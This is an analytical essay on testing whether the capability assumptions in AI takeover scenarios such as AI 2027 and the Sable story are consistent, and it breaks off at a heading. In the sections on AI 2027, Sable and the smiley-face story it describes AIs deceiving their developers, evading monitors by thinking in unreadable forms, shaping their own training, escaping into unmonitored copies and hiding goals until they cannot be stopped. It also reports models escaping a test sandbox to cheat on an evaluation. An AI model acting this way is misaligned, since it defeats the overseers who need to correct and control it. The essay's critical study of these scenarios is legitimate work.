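# Testing whether the capability assumptions in AI risk scenarios are consistent

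## What a capability profile is and when one is inconsistent

An AI risk scenario describes how artificial intelligence could come to do great harm, including who builds the system, what it can do, who tries to stop it and why they fail. Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers write these scenarios to find dangers early and to make vague worries specific. They assign different abilities and weaknesses to the main AI, to rival AIs and to the people who might resist.

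Critics often complain that these assignments are inconsistent. In the scenarios they object to, an AI can out-plan every army and intelligence service on Earth and defeat humanity, but it causes the disaster through an elementary mistake, such as misreading a request that a ten-year-old would understand. Their usual target is the story of the machine that turns the planet into paperclips. They argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would be too capable to make such a mistake. The critics are sometimes right, but sometimes they mistake a strange goal for a stupid one, or an uneven set of skills for an impossible one. Telling these cases apart requires a few definitions.

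### The terms

A scenario is a connected account of how the future could unfold, which need not be its author's prediction. A capability profile lists what an actor in the scenario can and cannot do, with a level for each ability. Actors include AIs, people, companies and governments. A required ability is one an actor must have for an event in the scenario to happen, and a required weakness is an ability an actor must lack for the event to happen.

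Suppose an AI talks a technician into connecting it to the internet and copies itself to a server abroad before anyone notices. For this to happen, the AI must be persuasive and fairly skilled with computers, and the laboratory's staff must be unable to spot several terabytes of data leaving the building. If the staff could have spotted the traffic but had switched off the alarm, the scenario relies on their propensity, which is what a person or system tends to do rather than what it is able to do.

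Much of the recent argument about profiles concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It describes month by month how AI might go from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by December 2027. The writers say their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that they are not recommending anything. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's systems run from Agent-0 to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher that secretly works against the company. The story splits when staff find evidence of this. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve its own ends, and a later AI wipes out humanity in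 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent line of systems, Safer-1 to Safer-4, and humans stay in control.

*AI 2027* is unusually explicit about its capability profiles. Its Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems very fast, but it is bad at even simple tasks that take a long time, such as beating a video game it has not played before. *AI 2027* also distinguishes ability from propensity. When OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, the scenario notes that the tests show only that the model is capable of this, not whether it would "want" to.

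The orthogonality thesis is a philosophical counterpart to that separation. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states it as the claim that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which are easy to build. So if a machine can outmanoeuvre a government but wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay (Bostrom's example), its odd goal doesn't imply that it lacks any ability. However, a machine that wants to please its owners but cannot work out what they meant lacks the ability to interpret instructions.

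### What consistency does and does not ask

A scenario makes assumptions about who can do what and when, and its author takes some causal links for granted. The scenario is internally consistent if at least one possible course of events makes all of these assumptions and causal links true.

People tend to forget L, the author's assumptions about how capabilities are linked. "This AI writes software at expert level" and "this AI cannot break into a computer" contradict each other only if the author also assumes that whatever training produces the first skill also produces skill at breaking in. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept such a link for Agent-1, saying that the training environments that teach it to write code and browse the web also make it a good hacker. They would have contradicted themselves if they had then described Agent-1 as helpless at hacking. An author with a different view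 of how training works could describe it that way without contradiction.

Most causal links are also looser than this. If expert coding usually but not always brings hacking skill, an AI with one without the other is surprising but possible. Critics who call a profile inconsistent have probably, in many cases, shown only that it is unlikely.

A capability profile can therefore be uneven without being inconsistent. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than any person but cannot read. In tests, the abilities of real AI systems are often uneven too. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments, point out that the worry about power-seeking AI depends on high ability at the particular tasks that help in gaining power, not on a single unified intelligence. They suggest the word "supercapability" for this high ability.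 Bostrom likewise allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain.

However, a scenario writer who gives up the idea of one general intelligence can no longer explain every new skill the plot needs by saying that the machine is superintelligent. The profile has to list each required ability separately, with a reason to think the machine has it.

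A scenario can be consistent and still be implausible, improbable or false. It is plausible if an informed reader finds its steps credible. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentator at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, praises the scenario but complains that its slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". This is an objection to the ending's plausibility, not its consistency, because unlikely lucky breaks can all happen in one world.

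Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true as told. A story of twenty steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has about a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20). *AI 2027* presents its story as one of many possible futures. According to a note its team added in November 2025, 2027 was their single most likely year at publication for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They therefore thought AGI was more likely to arrive after the story's date than by it. Neither the number of steps nor the early date makes the story inconsistent.

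Whether a scenario's assumptions are true depends on what actually happens. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors trail it by three to nine months. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant from the same group, AI Futures Project, puts two rivals only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead by the start of 2026. Events had departed from a premise of the first scenario, but its assumptions were still as consistent with each other as before. Kokotajlo seems to have expected some departure, since he hoped, in the note introducing *AI 2027* on an online forum, that the story would "rhyme with reality".

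### Four ways a profile can fail

The most obvious inconsistency is a pair of assumptions that directly contradict each other. For example, a scenario might describe an AI that reads every email in the company in the spring but is surprised in the autumn by a shutdown that the managers arranged by email. Contradictions like this are usually easy to fix, for instance by having the managers meet in a car park, but the fix is worth checking because it may add a new assumption about how careful the managers are.

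A subtler inconsistency arises when a scenario gives an AI one ability but denies it another that comes with the first. For example, an AI might talk a dozen officials into giving up their passwords yet be unable to tell that its owner is joking. Defenders of risk scenarios make this criticism as well as answer it. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) says that readers who accept an AI that invents starships but reject one that can handle social situations have "watched too much 1960s sci-fi". He argues that persuasion is an ordinary human skill, that some people are better at it, probably because they learn more from fewer encounters, and that a superintelligent AI could do the same.

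The strength of this argument depends on which abilities the scenario gives its AI. If the AI beats humans at every skill that training can improve, then it is almost by definition better at persuasion too, and denying this would be inconsistent. If the AI is superhuman only at research, the argument is much weaker, since many brilliant engineers are not persuasive. Alexander adds that the scenario would not change much if superhuman persuasion turned out to be impossible, so in the terms above, it is an ability that the AI has but the plot does not require.

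A capability profile can also be inconsistent when progress helps one actor but not others who should have it too. For example, an AI breaks into every bank in the world while the banks, which rent the same AI, still look for intruders with ten-year-old tools. An author can try to justify the gap with a reason such as secrecy, cost or slow procurement. OpenBrain, for instance, keeps its best models in-house for months at a time, though critics have disputed whether reasons of that kind are enough.

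Finally, abilities can arrive in an order or at a speed that the scenario's own premises rule out. For example, an AI might design its successor on a new kind of chip that only the successor is clever enough to invent. Inconsistent speeds are harder to spot without arithmetic. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a case in which the cost of training a given model halves every year under human researchers, until AI makes the research 100 times faster and the cost halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, the faster research runs into the same limits in a hundredth of the time, or roughly 18 to 37 days. They offer this as a caution about their own measure of research speed, but it also shows how a scenario's pace can be inconsistent. An author who accepted those limits and still had costs halving every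 3.65 days a year later would contradict the story's own premises, however intelligent the AI was.

### Why authors fall into these faults

Careful people make these mistakes partly because a writer who has already decided how the story ends must deal with whatever would prevent that ending, such as a suspicious regulator or a rival laboratory with a model nearly as good. The easiest fix is to make the obstacle dim, or the AI brilliant, for one scene. Each fix looks harmless on its own, but together they make up the capability profile, which may never have been written down in one place.

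The two endings of *AI 2027* are a small test of whether working backwards from an ending strains a scenario's capability assumptions, because they were written in different ways. The race ending came from writing the story period by period until it reached an ending, then scrapping it and starting again. *AI 2027* reports that this was done without aiming at any particular outcome, which is a sensible guard against bending the capability profile to suit the plot. The slowdown ending was written by starting from an outcome in which humans remain in control and looking for the most likely route to it from the same branching point. The commentator at MIRI found miracles in the slowdown ending. That fits the idea that working backwards strains the assumptions, but it is only one case, and miracles are not contradictions.

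The other reason is that authors leave background assumptions unstated. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such assumptions in the academic literature on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. They searched two large databases of journal articles on 27 September 2024 and narrowed the 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the three reviewers. Almost none of the papers stated the material, institutional or economic conditions for the futures they described. Most took steady growth in AI ability for granted, as though it didn't depend on chips, investment or politics. One of the few exceptions was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that hardware limits and falling research productivity stand in the way of runaway growth.

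Bareis and colleagues are open critics of this literature and think that it draws attention away from present harms. "Almost none" is their reading of the texts, and a more sympathetic reader might have been more generous. Their sample leaves out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place. They also did their search half a year before the publication of *AI 2027*, which does specify conditions of the kind they found missing, such as China holding about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and AI worldwide drawing 38 gigawatts at its peak that year. The unstated conditions may also be true. The review supports the narrower conclusion that a good part of the peer-reviewed work does not state its assumptions about growth, so a reader could not check them.

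The same goes for weaknesses. Bareis and colleagues quote the philosopher Leonard Dung on what a dangerous AI would presumably need: superiority over humans in some strategically important domains, such as planning, persuasion, hacking or science, and some notable competence in many others. This list of required abilities is clearer than most, but it omits what the AI would have to be bad at and what its human opponents would have to be unable to do. Charges of inconsistency mostly depend on those omitted entries. Bareis and colleagues propose a table of checking questions that would bring out part of what is missing. For instance, readers would ask whether an author expects AI abilities to grow linearly, exponentially or in some way that depends on circumstances, and what would count as proof that AGI had arrived.

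If an author has not written down the causal links in a scenario, a critic has to supply them before any contradiction can appear. The critic may then fault the scenario for a premise its author never held, and the author may avoid the criticism by disowning a premise that the plot plainly needs. Vague scenarios are the hardest to fault this way because they contain too little for anything to contradict. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have claimed only that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way to win, but they decided that this would lose much of the value of the exercise. They chose concrete dates and skills, which critics can check.

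## Turning a story into a list of required abilities and weaknesses

A scenario's plot implies a capability profile even if nobody has written one down. A reader can recover it by going through the story event by event and listing what each actor had to be able to do and what everyone else had to fail to do. This is tedious, but it gives the author and the critic a single list to argue about.

### The procedure

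1. Split the story into events. An event is a change that something later depends on. "The AI escapes" is usually several events, since getting out, finding computers to run on and staying unnoticed take different skills.
2. For each event, write down the actor and the ability that actor needs.
3. Give the lowest level of that ability that would do. If a competent burglar could have managed it, write "competent burglar", however brilliant the AI is in other chapters.
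4. Add the date, or at least the order.
5. List everyone who could have prevented the event, and the weakness each of them must have.
6. Note any other route to the same result.
7. Mark which entries the text states and which the reader inferred.

Readers have to infer the most at step 5. Authors explain how the AI got past one guard but seldom mention a second guard, an auditor or a customer who might have complained. The reader has to think of these people and then infer why they didn't stop the AI. The author may have a better explanation in mind, so a critic should first ask the author about any inferred entry.

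### The Sable story

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. Three chapters tell a story about Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic has just finished training. SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarizes the plot chapter by chapter. AI in Context's list of differences between the book's Sable scenario and its own video version quotes many of the technical passages.

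Sable has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs to work on hard mathematical problems. During the night, Sable's thinking drifts into forms the company's monitors can't recognise, and it finds a way to influence its next round of training. Galvanic then rents it out to corporations. Copies of Sable begin to work together, and one ends up running where nobody is watching. Over the following months, Sable gathers money and human helpers, holds back rival AI projects, and causes a pandemic that people can fight only with its help. Humans have already lost by the time Sable becomes superintelligent, three years after the story begins.

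| Event and date | Required ability and minimum level | Required weakness | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable plans without setting off alarms (first night) | Think in concepts that earlier models did not use | Galvanic's monitors recognise only the older kind of thinking | A more reckless operator runs a stolen copy |
| Training strengthens the thoughts Sable chose (next morning) | Solve several modest theorems; foresee the effect of training on itself | Engineers cannot tell what else they are reinforcing | Sable considers several other strategies |
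| An unmonitored copy runs on 2,000 GPUs (soon after release) | Coordinate copies; steal data and money as well as a skilled criminal group (level inferred) | Galvanic misses the theft; customers do not watch their copies (inferred) | Several, for both the theft and the chips |
| Sable substitutes its own design for Sable-mini, Galvanic's mass-market model (before that model's release) | Build a smaller model that shares its aims; alter company files | Galvanic does not check what it is releasing (inferred) | None given |
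| Rival AI projects falter (about five months after Sable-mini's release) | Disrupt many organisations at once | Rivals see no connection between their troubles (inferred) | Spoiled training runs, scandals, staff disputes, flawed chips |
| A pandemic makes people depend on Sable-mini (soon afterwards) | Design a pathogen beyond human skill (level inferred); devise treatments | A laboratory's safeguards fail; no one suspects an AI | Several ways into laboratories |

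In the fourth row, Sable tries to make itself smarter but finds that it can't without risking a change in its own goals. Yet it builds a Sable-mini that is exactly what it wants, and later a biomedical specialist that follows orders and is smarter than Sable in that field. These outcomes are consistent if a smaller or narrower model is easier to control than a smarter general one. That assumption seems reasonable, but the plot depends on it, so it belongs on the list of causal links.

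### The Riemann hypothesis

Galvanic's problems include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Sable solves a few of the others but leaves this one alone. In a passage that AI in Context quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Sable "could solve it" but that a proof would attract more attention than it wants. The plot therefore never uses the ability to prove the hypothesis. Galvanic only has to be pleased enough with the night's work to train on it, and several modest theorems achieve that.

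In May 2026, a writer in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* wondered about a puzzle "so complicated only a truly formidable superintelligence could resolve it". Six months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

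The proof puts AI well above the mathematical level that the second row requires. It falls slightly short of what Sable does in the story, because Sable needed no human partner. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The proof also doesn't show whether Claude could foresee the effects of its own training, run a secret network of copies or design a pathogen. Anyone who concludes from the proof that AI now has Sable's other abilities is assuming that they come with mathematical ability.

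Some of those abilities need separate evidence, and there is some for the third row. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the incident. The models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. The incident is evidence that models can break into systems, but not that a model could keep a copy of itself running in secret for months.

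### What the critics dispute

Some critics object to how suddenly Sable becomes dangerous. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for *Asterisk* magazine, Collier argues that the book's near-certainty about extinction depends on AI moving abruptly from below human level to above it, a premise the introduction covers in two sentences. Collier thinks developers will have more than one chance to get control right if progress is continuous.

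Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote a story without such an explosion. Sable cannot improve itself much until it controls the planet, and the molecular machines that Collier ridicules also come later. The order of events supports Harms, and neither development appears in the table. Collier conceded in the comments that the original wording was too extreme, but held to the narrower claim that Sable still wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape, and with a plan that works within months.

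Another commenter replied that only the degree was new. Collier seems partly right, because the first two rows require abilities that no earlier model in the story had used successfully. The desire is less new, since the book mentions models from 2024 that had considered how to avoid retraining.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* makes a related complaint, that the book draws a hard line between current AI and superintelligence when reality is much more continuous. Defenders of the story reply that gradual progress can still cross a line quickly. For example, under the standard Elo formula in chess, a player rated 382 points below an opponent can expect to score about 10%, and one rated 382 points above can expect about 90%. A chess program that gains 50 points a month goes from 10% to 90% against the same opponent in about 15 months, without any jump. If several dangerous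 abilities depend on the same underlying skill, they may all pass their thresholds in a short period. If one lags, the others keep improving, so the AI is already strong at them when the last one arrives.

I find no flaw in the arithmetic, but it shows only that a jump is unnecessary.

How long the crossing takes depends on the gap between the two players, and the opponent can improve too. If people defending themselves with AI gained 30 points a month while the attacker gained 50, the same crossing would take more than three years. Collier makes this point without numbers, calling takeover a "two-place function", meaning that no level of intelligence is enough by itself because the outcome also depends on how everyone else responds.

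Collier also doubts particular abilities, above all the biology in the last row. Biologists Collier consulted were very sceptical that anyone could do such work without many rounds of slow physical experiments. CSIS reports results consistent with this. Non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people could complete the work in a laboratory. "Skill at biology" should therefore be split into at least two entries, one for designing and one for making.

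*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) focuses on the human weaknesses in the Sable story. Sable, an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, arrives in a world with no meaningful AI regulation. Its makers do no real safety testing, and its first customers use it uncritically. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an autonomous AI during years of plague. Kraus calls these assumptions unrealistic in 2025 and "seriously implausible" in a world with AI as advanced as Sable.

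The entry on safety testing is partly Kraus's inference. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Galvanic was diligent in training its AIs not to escape and had validated its methods on earlier models. They explain on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that they made the company fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable", and insufficiently careful partly because that is realistic. So the weakness they state is that safeguards that worked on older models fail on a new one, which is much easier to believe than a company that doesn't test.

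By one timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI found its models coordinating exploits weeks before the Hugging Face incident, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days, the models had rebuilt their channel. That would make OpenAI about as careless as Galvanic. However, OpenAI publicly named its own models as the culprits after the incident, so at least one real investigation looked beyond human hackers. The developer's weakness therefore looks more plausible than it did when Kraus wrote, and the investigators' weakness looks less plausible.

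### When one route can replace another

Requirements are conjunctive if an event needs all of them and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. Most scenarios mix the two. Sable needs both a copy of itself outside Galvanic and computers to run it on, so those requirements are conjunctive. The ways of getting the computers are disjunctive, because Sable could pay for them with money from cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud or blackmail, or divert capacity from existing server farms.

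A story requires a particular weakness only if the same outcome could not happen without it. In this story, the pathogen gets out of a San Francisco institute partly because of a distracted security monitor and neighbours who play the bagpipes on a dare. The plot requires a lapse at some suitable laboratory, but not necessarily this one, which a critic could fairly call far-fetched. Sable has also been bribing researchers, funding questionable laboratories abroad and promoting laboratory automation, so an alert monitor in San Francisco might only have moved the outbreak elsewhere.

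A requirement is essential if it appears on the list of requirements for every route. Every route into a laboratory needs a pathogen design that works, so the ability to design the pathogen is essential. Every route also depends on investigators failing to trace the scheme back to Sable in time. Kraus's strongest objections concern shared weaknesses like this one, so adding more routes does not answer them. It may even make the weaknesses worse, since an AI that bribes, funds and lobbies at once leaves more evidence for investigators to find.

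CSIS uses two terms that help with the levels. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder is what the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and access. A state starts with much of its ladder built and a novice with very little, so the same AI can get a state through the gate and leave a novice far short of it. Musheno mostly considers cases where an AI supplies what people lack. In the Sable story, though, the AI often has the expertise, and people supply the money, physical labor and laboratory.

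This is a reason to list what the actor already has in each row. Nintil's essay on AI risk, *Set Sail For Fail?*, gives the extreme example of a small data centre running a very capable AI, which could do nothing of interest in the middle of the Amazon jungle and not much in seventeenth-century London. Musheno also asks evaluators to record whether an ability strengthens the defence. Sable-mini's skill at devising treatments obviously does, although in the story people also come to depend on Sable-mini because of that skill.

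### Two ways to get the list wrong

One mistake is to treat an illustrative detail as essential. Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of their story as a prediction. They compare the rest to a game against a strong chess program, where you can't foresee the moves but know you will lose. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, adds that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version and wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. Refuting one detail of the story therefore doesn't refute their prediction.

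We can test a detail by removing it and checking whether the story still reaches the same outcome. Nintil does this for AI risk in general, removing advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman manipulation. It concludes that an AI with speed, memory and better strategic planning would still be very dangerous, but it assumes the AI has an openly hostile goal, so it tests only abilities. AI in Context did something similar with the Sable story. Its video version leaves out the new way of combining machines into one mind, and its Sable reasons in words.

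However, removing one detail can make the story depend more on another. In the book, Galvanic's monitors fail because they can no longer understand Sable's thinking. If Sable reasons in words, the monitors might be able to read its plans, so there has to be another reason why nobody acts on them. The video may well supply one, but it has to go in the table as a required weakness. Even an author who calls every detail illustrative should give at least one complete route to the outcome.

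The other mistake is to word an ability so vaguely that no test could count against it. "Superhuman planning" is the most common example. If an AI's plan fails, someone can say its planning wasn't superhuman enough and keep the ability on the list. Harms comes close to this when he explains the book's position that sufficiently advanced, misaligned AI can't be controlled with the techniques people are likely to have, "basically by the definition of 'sufficient'". This makes the claim hard to refute but doesn't specify which AIs are sufficiently advanced. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on vague theoretical arguments throughout. The chess comparison has a similar problem. People know they will lose to a strong chess program because it has played a great many games under fixed rules, but there is no such record for taking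 over the world.

A usable entry specifies a task, an opponent, a time limit and the resources available. The third row might read "enter the network of a company with its own security team, starting with an ordinary customer's access, and remain unnoticed for a month". Evaluators could set up a safe version of this task. If the defenders caught a model in all of a hundred attempts, the author would have to explain what Sable has that the model lacks, or choose another route.

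## Lack of understanding or lack of motive

In the table for the Sable story, all the required weaknesses are in people. Other scenarios seem to require a weakness in the AI too, because it ruins the world by doing something its makers never intended. The oldest charge of inconsistency is about these scenarios. Whether it is right depends on whether the AI misunderstands its makers or understands them but wants something else.

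### The smiley faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving intelligent machines emotions instead of laws. Developers would train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic value. In a book chapter, Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as happy, and whether a superintelligence built on that network would fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

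Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions contradictory because the AI is supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face. He and Yudkowsky had been arguing about this for years. In May 2003, Hibbard's *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* responded to a version of the scenario in which the AI makes "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins".

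In a June 2006 email exchange, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky said friendliness. *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006) explains that an AI is its code, so nobody hands it the code to review and return if the code does the wrong thing. Yudkowsky also thinks people judge stupidity by how far a result is from what they themselves wanted. His example is the often-told story of an army's neural network that was supposed to spot camouflaged tanks and learned to spot cloudy days. If the army had wanted a cloud detector and got a tank detector, it would have called that stupid too.

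In his second email, six days later, Yudkowsky distinguishes being able to tell two things apart from sorting them the way a person hopes. Suppose the AI's training data has three human smiles on the "plus" side and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car on the "minus" side. Later it meets two new smiles and three smileys. "Human smile" and "anything with a smile shape" both fit the training data perfectly, but only the second includes the smileys. A more intelligent AI sees the difference between a smile and a smiley in finer detail, but it can't learn from the new pictures which rule its trainers had in mind.

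This removes the contradiction if the AI has a crude rule that determines what it pursues and, separately, accurate knowledge of people that it uses for planning. Hibbard's objection still applies if the AI also uses the crude rule for planning, because an AI that mistook stickers for programmers when making plans would have trouble leaving the building.

By 2004 Hibbard had changed the proposal so that the AI would keep learning to recognise happiness and people's agreement would correct it. Yudkowsky thought this had the same flaw, since the AI could instead fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" His objection is fair if the AI seeks the sound of agreement, but a design that made agreement matter in some other way would need a separate argument.

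### The dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacks a similar story by Luke Muehlhauser from a MIRI FAQ. In it, a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore sees a "glaring inconsistency" in an AI that is clever enough to be unstoppable but believes that benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. He argues that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who suggested this.

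Loosemore blames an assumption called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An AI built on this doctrine cannot consider that its reasoning has failed, even when it meets strong evidence that its conclusion is wrong, such as its programmers shouting at it. But a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it cuts its searches short when it runs out of resources. It would therefore know it was fallible but act as if it were not. Loosemore expects such a machine to notice the conflict and redesign itself to take more account of context, as human minds do. Loosemore also points out that about seven billion human minds existed in 2014, but no working example of a rigidly logical AI at a human level.

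Readers challenged this in an online thread, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* One replied that neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser believes the doctrine, and that their AI would listen to the protests, correct its beliefs about what the programmers want and carry on, because nobody programmed it to want the same things. Another reader noticed that Loosemore seemed to have two doctrines in mind. In the first, an AI does something foolish because it thinks it is right. In the second, it sees that the plan is foolish but is compelled to carry it out. Loosemore said the second was closer to the paper's meaning.

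That concession matters because an AI that keeps a false belief against overwhelming evidence is hard to reconcile with superintelligence, but a compelled AI has no false belief. It can know that its designers meant something else and still act against their intent, just as an employee can understand a dress code and ignore it. The knowledge and the behavior conflict only if the scenario also assumes that a system which knows its goal came from a mistake will correct the goal. Loosemore accepts something like this assumption, and MIRI's writers don't. The self-repair argument depends on it too. An AI that wants smiling faces has a reason to fix any reasoning error that leads to fewer of them, but that gives it no reason to stop wanting them.

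Loosemore makes a better argument later in the thread, which is that some planning systems really would behave as the stories describe, but they would behave incoherently throughout their development and never learn enough to outsmart humanity. This is a strong objection to scenarios about an AI that takes everything literally, because such a machine would misread textbooks and its own notes as badly as it misreads requests. The objection has less force against an AI that reads everything well but has one misplaced goal, which happens to match its designers' wishes while the AI is weak. Yudkowsky's chapter describes this second kind of AI, which "appears to work fine during development". Anyone proposing such a scenario still has to explain why years of testing didn't expose the goal.

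### Pinker's version

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the charge famous and added a second one, against the humans in the scenarios. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he calls the stories of paperclips, smileys and dopamine drips "self-refuting". He argues that they assume humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains but "so imbecilic" that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Judging the charge against the humans requires evidence about how real laboratories behave. The charge against the AI rests on Pinker's claim that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

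As a claim about ability, this seems right. However, Pinker writes in the same essay that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". By that distinction, the paperclip machine may understand what people meant and simply lack the motive to do it. Pinker also describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of its own domain. If so, an AI that is superb at chemistry and poor at conversation shouldn't be surprising, let alone self-contradictory.

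Pinker could answer that an AI can't take over a world full of people without being able to converse. This is a good answer, and it gives critics a narrower objection that is much harder to escape. If the AI in a scenario deceives or bargains with anyone, it must be able to work out what people mean. It is then inconsistent for the same AI to lack this skill when it reads its instructions.

### Where the reply about motive works

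In a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes at length, Yudkowsky replies to critics like Hibbard that an AI's motives all come from its code. He says the critics imagine a ghost in the machine, an agent with decent motives of its own that receives the code as instructions and reinterprets them when the programmer has made a mistake. Programmers could add an instruction to do what they mean, but that instruction is code too, and they can get it wrong. For example, an AI that wants the programmers to be satisfied with its code might satisfy them more fully by rewiring their brains. "The genie knows, but doesn't care" is the usual slogan for this view, and a commenter uses it in the thread about Loosemore's paper.

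Loosemore asks why, in the rewiring example, an AI that is supposed to check with its programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before asking. The answer depends on what the programmers built. Rewiring makes sense if they gave the AI the goal of having satisfied programmers. But if they built a rule that blocks every action until they approve it, rewiring breaks that rule, and the scenario's author should describe the bug or loophole that makes it possible.

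Telling an AI to do what people mean also poses a problem of timing. A very simple system can't follow the instruction because it doesn't understand it. A very advanced system understands it but may already have other goals, in which case it would treat the instruction only as information about what people want. Developers therefore have to give the system the motive to follow the instruction once it can understand it but before it has acquired other goals.

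The reply about motive shows only that a brilliant AI with a terrible goal isn't contradictory. It gives no reason to expect the terrible goal, and it doesn't help when the plot needs the AI to believe something false. Suppose an AI runs a country's missile warning system and wants peace exactly as its owners do, but starts a war because it mistakes sunlight on clouds for a launch. This plot depends on poor perception, so if the same AI could pick out a single submarine from orbit two pages earlier, the author needs to explain why it failed here.

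### A test for the plot

These arguments suggest testing whether the plot would still work if the AI fully understood its designers' intentions. The test is to add a scene in which the AI correctly writes down what its designers wanted and why its plan would horrify them. If the story still reaches the same ending, the plot needs a motive, and "misunderstands its instructions" can be removed from the list of required weaknesses. Otherwise, the plot needs the misunderstanding, and the author has to reconcile it with the AI's other abilities.

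The smiley-face story passes the test, because an AI that pursues whatever its old classifier accepts will go on making smileys even after it has written an excellent essay on human happiness. But the added scene does change the story. An AI that knows its designers would be horrified also knows that they would switch it off, so it has a reason to behave well until they can't. In the passage that Hibbard quoted in 2003, Yudkowsky had already allowed for an AI that waits because it calculates that it would lose a fight. The repaired story therefore requires the AI to be good at concealment and its testers to be bad at detecting it, neither of which was necessary when the AI was merely confused.

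Muehlhauser's story about the jars is inconsistent as he worded it. It begins with a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity" that goes wrong when it discovers unexpected implications of its criteria. But a machine that was benevolent and fully understood how people feel about jars would leave them alone. Muehlhauser could make the story consistent by dropping the word "successfully" and saying that the machine maximises some measurement of happiness, which its designers mistook for benevolence.

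The test is inconclusive when the designers have no settled intention. If a city council asks an AI to make housing fairer and its members disagree about what is fair, there may be nothing definite for the AI to understand. The test also misses errors about anything but intentions, such as the one about sunlight on the clouds. For those, the question is whether the plot would still work if the AI knew the relevant facts.

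### What language models change

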